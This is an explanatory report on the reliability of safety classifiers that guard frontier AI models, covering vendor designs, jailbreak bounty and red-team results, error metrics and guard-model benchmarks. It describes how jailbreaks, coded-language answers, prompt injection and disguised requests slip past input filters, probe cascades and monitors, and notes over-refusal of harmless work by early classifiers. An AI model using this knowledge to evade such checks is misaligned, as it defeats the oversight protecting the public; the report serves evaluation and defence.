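# How reliable are the safety classifiers that guard frontier AI models?

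## What safety classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for harm and can block those that score too high. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all run such classifiers alongside the main model, which answers the user. The classifier is usually far smaller than the main model. Online platforms have long used similar tools to moderate hate speech and sexual content. A newer use is guarding against rare and very serious misuse, namely help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks.

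Developers also train the main model itself to refuse such requests, but prompts called jailbreaks can get a protected model to give help it should refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on thousands of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The model blocked 14% of them on its own and 95% with classifiers added. Trained refusals have improved a great deal since then. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, Astra on its own refused 97.3% of a fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. OpenAI built that set to break its older models, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI still runs classifiers on top of Astra.

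### One request, start to finish

Suppose a user asks for help with a laboratory procedure that could be used to make a weapon. An input classifier, which checks only the request, may screen it first and can block it before the main model responds. If the request passes, the main model may still refuse because of its own training, though some developers now train for more selective responses. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a form of training based on the safety of the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. A model trained this way can explain a subject in general terms and leave out the detail that would make the answer usable.

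Models send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an output classifier has to check an answer while it is still being generated. The classifier updates its score at every token, based on the text so far, and the stream stops once the score passes a threshold. The user may already have read the text sent before then, so it matters how early the score rises. OpenAI's recent models have an extra step for higher-risk uses. A suspicious pattern pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content, and generation then either resumes or ends.

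Companies handle flagged requests differently. Often the user gets a refusal. Some systems offer a fallback, sending the flagged request to a less capable model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex can retry a prompt on a weaker model, an option OpenAI added because its safeguards interfere with harmless work. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, Anthropic similarly advises developers who build on Claude to detect the block, retry automatically on the older Sonnet 4, and keep a log to spot patterns of false alarms. By contrast, xAI promises in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models".

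Flags can also accumulate on an account. OpenAI may send an account that crosses certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer, and it can restrict, suspend or ban the account. Later review may therefore still catch misuse that a classifier missed, but by then the user has the answer.

### How Anthropic builds a classifier

Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution, their term for a list of plain-language rules that name both forbidden and permitted content. The version for chemical weapons forbids acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and permits listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the permitted list, a classifier tends to treat the whole subject as suspect. When the team later wanted fewer false alarms, one of its first steps was to expand that list.

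The team then uses the rules to generate training examples. A version of Claude without refusal training writes requests that cover every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals. The team translates the examples, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning. A language model also generates new attacks. The training data includes harmless conversations from outside contractors so that the classifier learns what ordinary use looks like. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers caught more jailbreaks at the same false-alarm limits with a larger model, more data or more kinds of variation.

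Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a narrower task, turns these examples into a classifier. For the output classifier the task has a twist, because it must judge an answer it has only partly seen. Call the tokens of a full answer t₁ to t_T, and let y = 1 if the full answer is harmful. At each position k the classifier estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k),

the probability that the whole answer will turn out harmful given its first k tokens. Training penalizes the gap between this estimate and the true label at every position. In use, one estimate above the threshold is enough to stop the stream, so the score that counts is the highest one reached so far. The team therefore shifted the training gradually from the estimate at each position towards this running maximum, which worked better but made training unstable when applied from the start.

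A classifier blocks anything that scores above its threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within limits on false alarms that they had set beforehand. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, false alarms could increase by at most 0.5% over the unguarded model. The limit was 5% on single-turn WildChat requests, and an increase of 5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look risky.

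In an earlier prototype, the team put robustness first. The classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so the prototype could not have been sold as a product. Anthropic invited 405 selected applicants to attack it in a bounty program, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The later chemical-weapons version added 0.38% to the refusal rate.

### The 2026 design: a probe, then a second stage

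In the 2025 design, one classifier read requests and another read answers, each in isolation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this separation, because an answer in coded language looks harmless when read without the request. Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It checks the request first, then keeps checking as the answer grows. The team reused its input classifier for this without special training, but running it took about 50% more compute than the older pair. In red teaming, where people attack a safeguard to measure it, attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt.

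To reduce computation, the team added a simpler first check called an activation probe. The probe uses the main model's internal state instead of text. This state is a long list of numbers that the model already computes for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. For a 27-billion-parameter open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, or some twenty thousand times as many.

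A probe this simple needs careful training. If an answer opens harmlessly and turns dangerous halfway, the label still covers the whole exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to give intermediate harm scores to harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, which avoids raising the scores of harmless openings. They also average the score over 16 neighboring tokens, so that a spike on one token does not end a conversation.

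The finished system is a cascade in which the probe screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier, which the team fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, run alongside the live service, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%. The system used roughly a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier had used on its own.

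Because the probe only escalates exchanges and does not refuse them, its threshold can be set low. A high rate of false alarms at this stage uses computing time but does not inconvenience users. The weak point of a cascade is that a harmful exchange the probe scores as harmless never reaches the better classifier, so the system can catch only what the probe escalates.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI run

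OpenAI's system also has two tiers, but the first is a fast filter that checks only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the message goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a language model trained to place the answer in a taxonomy of threats and block the high-risk categories. With GPT-5.6, in July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read the activations of its two larger models, Sol and Terra. These classifiers feed into the topic filter and can also trigger the pause in streaming described earlier. OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It trains the main model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, hoping that the two will not fail on the same requests.

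Anthropic's probe checks for signs of a jailbreak, while OpenAI's filter checks whether the subject is biology. Recognizing a subject is presumably easier, but filtering by subject sends many harmless biology requests to the second tier for further checking. A request disguised well enough not to look like biology could also bypass the second tier, unless the other classifiers flag it.

Google has published more about its research than about its finished product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that the work informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. In the cascade it studies, a request passes if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, is flagged if the score is above an upper threshold, and otherwise goes to a language model for a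 decision. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary harmless traffic. Their study covers only requests, not the model's answers. Google's corporate documents are more general. The *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) lists "safety filters" among the protections outside the model, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names the severe risks that the company tracks, including weapons information and cybersecurity.

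xAI once published something that the others rarely do, the miss rate of a filter by itself. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) the input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry requests. When the testers added prompt injection, text meant to override a system's instructions, it missed 20% and 12%. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) has a sentence to the effect that the filter refuses almost all direct requests in these areas. For Grok 4.6, xAI describes a layered stack in which input and topic filters operate on "some deployment surfaces", and gives refusal figures for the stack: 100% of dangerous requests in its own biology and chemistry sets.

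LatchBio, a company that tests models on biosecurity tasks, concluded that Grok 4.6's refusals came mainly from the model itself and not from input classifiers, so the 100% can't be credited to the filters. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of LatchBio's own tasks. That rate is lower because these tasks disguise their harmful purpose, while the requests in the other test are openly dangerous.

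### Counting errors in 1,000 requests

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 requests, of which 20 are truly harmful. The numbers are invented and kept round.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches (here 16 of 20, or 80%). The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it misses (20%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful (16 of 65, or about 25%). The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier flags (6.5%). The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful (2%).

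These quantities hang together:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

precision = base rate × recall ÷ flag rate

Precision falls sharply when harmful requests are rare. Suppesing the same classifier, with its 80% recall and 5% false-positive rate, screens a million requests of which one in 10,000 is harmful, it catches 80 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly flags 49,995 harmless ones. Its precision drops from 25% to about 0.16%. The real rate may be even lower than one in 10,000 for weapons questions on a popular chatbot. Developers who want to block requests automatically therefore need false-positive rates far below 5%, which is why Anthropic calibrates to fractions of a percent.

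A flag rate is the easiest of these figures to publish because a company can calculate it from its logs without knowing which requests were harmful. It also limits how high the false-positive rate can be. If a system flags 0.05% of traffic and nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%. But a low flag rate is not evidence that a classifier catches harmful requests, since a classifier that was switched off would flag nothing and miss all of them.

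Counting these errors requires deciding which requests are harmful, and that depends on policy. OpenAI's second tier deliberately blocks some dual-use help (help with both peaceful and harmful uses), such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. A virologist whose request is blocked will call this a false positive, but the block is correct under OpenAI's rules, and vetted researchers can apply for looser settings. Two companies could run identical classifiers and report different error rates because they define harmful requests differently.

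### Moving the threshold

A classifier produces scores, so its recall and false-positive rate depend on the chosen threshold. The example below shows an invented classifier on the same 1,000 requests at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful caught (of 20) | Harmless flagged (of 980) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 196 | 95% | 20% | 9% |
| Middle | 16 | 49 | 80% | 5% | 25% |
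| High | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.5% | 67% |

Going from the middle setting to the low one catches three more harmful requests but adds 147 false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a miss could lead to. It would clearly be a bad trade for hate speech, but a developer might well accept it for a step towards a biological weapon. For that reason, some developers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless, a practice known as keeping a safety margin. A recall figure means little without its false-positive rate, because a classifier that blocks everything has 100% recall.

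Better training can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, whereas moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other. Sharma and colleagues rebuilt a prototype that had refused 44% of traffic, using more rules for harmless content and more varied data. False alarms on Claude.ai traffic fell to about 1.74%, and fewer of the old attack prompts got through. However, those prompts were written to attack the prototype, and no one had yet tailored attacks to the new version, so the improvement in robustness is less certain than the drop in false alarms.

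### Recall, attack success and universal jailbreaks

Recall describes a classifier. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful help, describes the whole protected system, and the two can be far apart. For an attack to succeed, several things must go wrong in a row:

attack success rate = P(input check misses) × P(main model complies) × P(output check misses) × P(answer is useful)

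Each probability here applies only to the attempts that got past the earlier steps. If a classifier misses a request, the main model may still refuse it, and no harm follows. The system can also fail when the classifier correctly flags an answer. During Anthropic's bounty program, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team discovered that the output classifier had flagged the answer, but a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

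Attack success rates also depend heavily on which attempts go into the denominator. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts and counted a success when the answer had at least half the harmful detail of an unrestricted model's. Claude without any safety training gave such answers about 16% of the time. Refusal training lowered that to 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both input and output classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The other 84% of attacks failed even without safeguards, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so much that the answers no longer contained what the graders were looking for. The classifiers stopped roughly 96% of the attempts that would have succeeded against the trained model, since the success rate fell from 14% to 0.5%. Their recall was not 99.5%, because that figure includes attempts that would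 have failed without them.

The same paper's chemical-weapons test, the one with the 14% and 95% block rates, used only attempts that worked on an unrestricted model. These attempts succeeded against the trained model in 86% of cases and against the guarded system in just under 5%. Judged by attack success rate, this guarded system looks ten times worse than the one in the other test. But its classifiers stopped at least 94% of the attempts that would have succeeded without them, which is about the same share as in the other test. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in subject, classifier version and definition of success, but it shows that an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for the unguarded model.

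A universal jailbreak is a method that works on most harmful questions in a domain, not just a single successful attempt. Sharma and colleagues worry about it most because a person without training would need many correct answers in a row to make progress on a weapon. In the tests of Anthropic's 2026 cascade, testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand. If that vulnerability had been universal and had leaked, the low rate would not have mattered, because anyone with the method could have used it to get answers to most harmful questions in the domain.

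Studies use different cut-offs for what counts as a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues looked for a method that would get a model to answer all ten of their test questions in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions, counting answers to more than five as a high-risk vulnerability and answers to all eight as a universal jailbreak. For OpenAI's outside testers, prohibited answers on "multiple examples" were enough for a first pass, which was followed by longer tests of hacking ability. The count also depends on who is searching. The bounty program for an earlier two-stage version of Anthropic's cascade found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the program found some using automated tools and considerable effort.

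All three kinds of figures have been published for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards. The two-tier monitor had a recall of 80.6% on OpenAI's deliberately difficult test set. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search let the attacker solve 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, and 0% after OpenAI added further protections. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing up to launch, often within hours. Its testers had more access to the safeguards' inner workings than a real attacker would have.

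## Tests on labelled data and recall by category of harm

The simplest way to measure a safety classifier is to run it on examples already marked harmful or harmless and count the errors. Outsiders can rarely run the classifiers behind Claude or ChatGPT separately from the rest of the system, so public benchmarks mostly test guard models, which are safety classifiers that anyone can download. These benchmarks show large gaps in general content moderation and contain very little about weapons.

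### Fourteen guard models on 79,331 examples

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 English examples, of which 43,393 counted as harmful. The models had between 110 million and 20 billion parameters, the learned numbers commonly used to measure a model's size. Qwen Guard, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of the harmful examples. Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, caught 33%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the largest model tested, caught 25%.

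Size explained almost none of the difference in recall between the 14 models (the correlation was 0.21, which could easily be chance with so few models). A larger version of the same classifier could still be better, because the models also differ in their training data and in what their makers wanted them to flag. Sharma and colleagues varied the size of one classifier design and found that larger versions caught more jailbreaks.

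The examples come from four older datasets. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, supplies 67,521 of them, and BeaverTails, a set of human-annotated chatbot exchanges, supplies 11,553. The remaining 257 come from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of requests that a model should refuse. Every harmless example comes from RealToxicityPrompts, so the benchmark does not measure how often a guard model flags harmless questions to a chatbot.

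### Why recall figures at different thresholds can't be compared

Qwen Guard ranked first but raised many false alarms. The published recall and precision imply that it flagged about 46% of the harmless examples, compared with 11% for Llama Guard 4 and 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

Much of the difference is due to one scoring decision. Qwen Guard gives one of three answers (safe, controversial or unsafe), and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as harmful. If they had counted it as harmless, the same outputs would have given a recall of 46.75% and tenth place. The false-positive rate would have fallen to about 7%, level with gpt-oss-safeguard, so the two models can be compared fairly at that setting. Qwen Guard then catches 47% of the harmful examples and gpt-oss-safeguard catches 25%, a much smaller lead than 84% to 25%.

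Giving every classifier the same numerical threshold would not solve the problem, because a score of 0.9 means different things in different models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 1,400 items from seven datasets. The general-purpose models were on average 94% confident in their verdicts and right 74% of the time. Some were also sensitive to trivial prompt changes. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" switched the main type of error between false alarms and misses in 4 of 12 tests.

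The labels can also depend on a threshold. Those in RealToxicityPrompts come from Perspective API, an automated tool that scores text for toxicity, and Harsh and colleagues counted an example as harmful if its highest score was above 0.5. When they lowered the cut-off to 0.3, 91% of the whole benchmark counted as harmful and Qwen Guard's recall was 71%. When they raised it to 0.7, about 24% counted as harmful and its recall was 92%, but its precision fell from 97% to 34%. Qwen Guard's answers were the same each time, so only the labels had changed. The top three models kept their order at every cut-off, so the ranking depends less on the cut-off than the percentages do.

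Each score in these labels is an average over a prompt and the text that followed it, but the guard models were tested on the prompts alone. Some of their "misses" may therefore be harmless prompts that were followed by toxic text.

### Recall by category

The benchmark has eight categories of harm, based on a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. The table shows the average recall of all 14 models and the individual recall of three of them.

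| Category | Average of 14 | Qwen Guard | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78% | 98% | 82% | 61% |
| Violence | 71% | 98% | 81% | 37% |
| Hate speech | 62% | 89% | 33% | 34% |
| Sexual content | 59% | 89% | 30% | 27% |
| Health misinformation | 57% | 82% | 57% | 22% |
| Harassment | 54% | 78% | 19% | 23% |
| Profanity | 51% | 76% | 12% | 9% |
| Threats | 43% | 73% | 21% | 11% |

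No model led in every category. EthicalEye, a classifier with 270 million parameters, caught 92% of profanity, more than any other model, but only 19% of violence. The suicide and self-harm figures come from just 173 examples.

Llama Guard 4 did well on violence and self-harm but badly on harassment, threats and profanity, missing 88% of the profanity. Harsh and colleagues suggest that it relies on keywords instead of meaning, but keyword matching should work best on profanity. More likely, its maker never meant it to block swearing.

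On HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which consist of requests for harmful help, Llama Guard 4 caught 92% and 93% of the requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81% and 83%. On RealToxicityPrompts, Llama Guard 4 caught only 22% and gpt-oss-safeguard 20%. That dataset supplies nearly three quarters of the harmful examples, so overall recall mostly measures how often a model flags rude text. Qwen Guard ranked first overall but caught only 55% of the StrongREJECT requests, while each of the next five models caught all of them. The overall ranking could therefore easily mislead someone choosing a classifier to detect misuse.

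In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar unevenness across professional domains. They collected more than 150 published safety policies in eight domains, including finance, law and cybersecurity, and extracted over 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that broke each rule. The team also generated harmless counterparts on the same topics, so a classifier cannot score well just by recognizing the topic.

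Kang and colleagues tested 19 classifiers, and recall in cybersecurity ranged from 0.4% for one of OpenAI's moderation services to 90.2% for GPT-4o used as a classifier. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the cybersecurity violations, 29% of those in code generation and less than 4% of those based on the EU AI Act. The older Llama Guard 2 caught 86% in cybersecurity, so newer versions were not reliably better. Guard models also often tended to miss violations rather than raise false alarms. A developer who uses one to protect against serious misuse may therefore need to make it stricter first.

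### What an F1 score hides

Many benchmarks combine precision and recall in a single number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a classifier can't score well by flagging almost nothing. But F1 also changes with the share of harmful items in the test set, even if the classifier itself stays the same. The invented classifier from the previous section has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On 1,000 requests of which 20 are harmful, its F1 is 38%. On a test set with 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, it would catch 400 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 25 of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 86%.

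A useless classifier that flags everything still gets a respectable F1 score when harmful examples are common. In the 14-model benchmark, where 55% of the examples are harmful, it would score 71%. Eight of the 14 guard models scored lower.

Two models with similar F1 scores can also behave very differently. ShieldGemma, from Google, and PoliteGuard, a politeness classifier from Intel, scored 59% and 58% in that benchmark. ShieldGemma caught 45% of the harmful examples and flagged about 12% of the harmless ones. PoliteGuard caught 59% of the harmful examples but flagged about 54% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

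Averaging F1 scores over several datasets adds another complication, because F1 depends partly on the share of prompts that are unsafe. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models by their average F1 on three public datasets, which have 7,232 prompts in total and are weighted equally. In ToxicChat, about 7% of prompts are toxic, and a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 13%. In XSTest, 44% are unsafe, and the same classifier would get 62%. Artificial Analysis did the benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models compared, but says it carried out the analysis independently.

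Artificial Analysis also plots recall against the share of harmless prompts that each model lets through. It advises developers of high-stakes products to give more weight to recall on the harms in their own domain than to overall F1.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, conceals the same thing. In Hu's tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Hu weighs the two errors against each other as an expected cost per item:

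cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the base rate and λ is how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. Gemma 2 9B flags 27% of harmless items and misses 7.5% of harmful ones. If the two errors are equally bad, the expected loss per request is 0.10 for OLMo and 0.27 for Gemma. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, it is 5.5 for OLMo and 1.0 for Gemma. An F1 score does not include λ and counts a missed insult the same as a missed weapons request.

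### Datasets disagree about what is harmful

The seven datasets in Hu's benchmark differ in how they define harm and in what kind of text they label. BeaverTails marks a request and its answer together as harmful if any of 14 kinds of harm is present. Another dataset marks immoral actions, even if nobody would want a chatbot to block a description of them. In ToxiGen, people rated statements about social groups from 1 to 5 for toxicity. Hu counted a 4 or 5 as harmful and left out the 3s, which are presumably the hardest to judge.

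Most of the disagreement comes from differences between these definitions, and much less from careless labelling. When two language models relabelled 150 of the items under each dataset's own rules, they largely reproduced the original labels, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.87 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

A guard model therefore scores poorly on any dataset whose rules differ from its own. ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items in Hu's tests, and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which leaves out most of what BeaverTails labels as harmful. Scores can also be too high, because some guard models were trained on data that overlaps with the test sets, and accuracy tends to drop on unfamiliar data.

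The model gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads and applies a written policy each time it is used, scored very differently on two tests. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the 20-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, using OpenAI's own policies. In the 14-model comparison, which used policies written for the NIST categories, its F1 was 38%. The test items also differed, so the gap can't be due to the policies alone.

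The same report includes a harder internal test, which gives the model several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the model's verdict is right under all of them. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard got 43.6% and 46.3% of items right, and OpenAI's in-house safety reasoner got 52.2%. Accuracy on a single policy would be higher. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from a policy.

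### Very few examples concern weapons

None of these benchmarks gives a recall figure for chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. Only one has a figure for cybersecurity.

| Benchmark | Size | Chemical, biological, nuclear | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh and colleagues | 79,331 | Number not given, probably under 257 | Removed |
| Kang and colleagues | Over 100,000 | Not among the eight domains | One of eight domains |
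| Artificial Analysis | 7,232 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Hu | About 1,400 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | Not given | No separate figure | No separate figure |

The gap in the 14-model comparison is deliberate. Harsh and colleagues excluded cybercrime, terrorism and weapons because they treated them as matters of security, which the NIST framework separates from safety. They removed 132 HarmBench requests about cybercrime and other illegal activity, 109 StrongREJECT requests about non-violent crime and illegal goods, and the terrorism and weapons items in BeaverTails.

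Any chemical or biological requests that remained are probably among the 257 examples from HarmBench and StrongREJECT. A guard model that missed all 257 would lose at most 0.6 percentage points of overall recall. Even a perfect score on so few examples would be consistent with a real miss rate of 1% or more.

The cybersecurity domain in GuardSet-X is larger, but it mixes phishing and malware with the exploitation of software flaws. A classifier could have 90% recall across the whole domain but much lower recall on the advanced attacks that worry developers most.

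Public datasets may never fill this gap, since a realistic collection of weapons questions and answers would itself be dangerous. OpenAI keeps the details of its biological threat scenarios private for that reason and shares them only with selected outside experts. The available recall figures for the rarest and most serious harms therefore come mainly from the developers.

### What developers publish about their own classifiers

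OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, gives the recall of its two-tier monitor in both biology and cybersecurity.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| On requests | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| On answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The figures measure the two tiers together. A harmful exchange counts as a miss whether the topic filter failed to pass it on or the safety reasoner classified it as harmless, so the table does not show which tier is weaker. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate, precision or number of test items alongside these results.

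The test set has three sources: borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior not yet seen in use. Subject experts and OpenAI employees checked them. Because OpenAI deliberately made the set difficult, the miss rates of 5.2% and 19.4% are probably higher than they would be for direct requests. They don't predict how the monitor would perform against an attacker who keeps adjusting a prompt until it works.

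Checking both the request and the answer helped less than it could have, apparently because the two checks tend to miss the same exchanges. In biology, the monitor missed 12.3% of requests and 10.3% of answers. If these misses were independent, and the overall figure counts an exchange as caught when either check flags it, only about 1.3% of exchanges would escape both checks. The actual figure was 5.2%. In cybersecurity, the expected figure would be 5.1%, and the actual one was 19.4%. In both areas, the actual figure was about four times the expected one.

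xAI reported a lower miss rate, 3% in biology, for Grok 4.1's input filter. The two companies used different tests and definitions of harm, so this does not show that xAI had the better filter.

An outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much results depend on which requests a model is expected to refuse. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, runs BioTIER, which tests whether a protected model refuses harmful biology requests and answers harmless ones. According to OpenAI, Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. This figure includes both refusals by the main model and blocks by the safeguards, so one would expect it to be higher than the monitor's 94.8%. The most likely reason it is lower is that SecureBio wants models to refuse more than OpenAI's policy forbids, though SecureBio has also noted that the answers Sol did give vary widely in risk.

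GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the same category of requests. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol, so some of its higher recall may come from a stricter setting. The test does not show how much of the change came from the classifiers and how much from the main model.

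## Experiments with unfamiliar data

A classifier usually does best on data that resembles its training data, and live traffic often doesn't. This difference between the data used to train or test a classifier and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

Inputs can shift away from a classifier's training data for many reasons. Users raise topics that the training data left out, write in other languages and paste in very long documents. Some conversations turn harmful only after many messages, which a classifier that checks one message at a time can miss. AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web search, produce logs of tool calls that look nothing like a chat. Replacing the main model changes the style of the answers and the internal state that an activation probe uses, so the old probe's weights no longer fit. Users who are blocked change their wording, so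 more of the harmful traffic takes forms that the classifier misses.

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defenses by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), concludes that many of these defenses do not adapt readily to other models, types of attack or settings. More recent experiments measure how much accuracy is lost.

### Withholding one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets into a set of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password and prompt injections in emails or tool results. Fomin built simple activation probes for four open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. These classifiers use the model's internal state at the end of the user's message and are similar in form to the first stage of Anthropic's cascade.

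Fomin tested each probe in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the prompts, splits them into five parts, and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. Every test prompt therefore comes from a source that is also in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing withholds each dataset in turn, trains the probe on the rest, and tests it on the withheld one. Fomin merged two similar datasets, so this took 17 rounds.

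The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A pooled AUC combines the scores from all rounds before comparing them. Pooling was necessary because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts.

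| Main model | Pooled AUC, cross-validation | Pooled AUC, one dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the overestimate at 8.0 to 16.5 points of 0.01 each, although the rounded figures for the smallest model suggest 16.9. For Llama, a harmless prompt outscored a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% when a dataset was withheld from training, about 22 times as often. Pooling the scores may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because it compares scores from probes trained on different data.

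The results varied widely between datasets. The Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 43% of those in HarmBench. When Fomin withheld both datasets together, which is closer to what happens when a new topic appears, recall on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%. The main model also mattered. On a set of prompt injections in tool results, the probe caught 98.9% with Llama and none with the smallest Qwen. A developer that replaces its main model therefore can't assume that a new probe trained in the same way will have the old one's strengths.

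### Dataset shortcuts

A dataset shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right label only because of how someone put the data together. One of Fomin's datasets consists entirely of harmless business emails from the company Enron. A classifier can learn that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless, and it will do well on further Enron emails without having learned anything about attacks. The Llama probe wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of Enron emails when its training data included that dataset. The rate rose to 17% when the dataset was withheld from training, probably because most of the remaining emails in the collection contained attacks.

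To count shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the internal state down into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. A classifier trained on these features gives each a weight, and Fomin checked how much of that weight remained when a dataset was missing:

retention = lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

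A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. One feature that fired far more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was missing.

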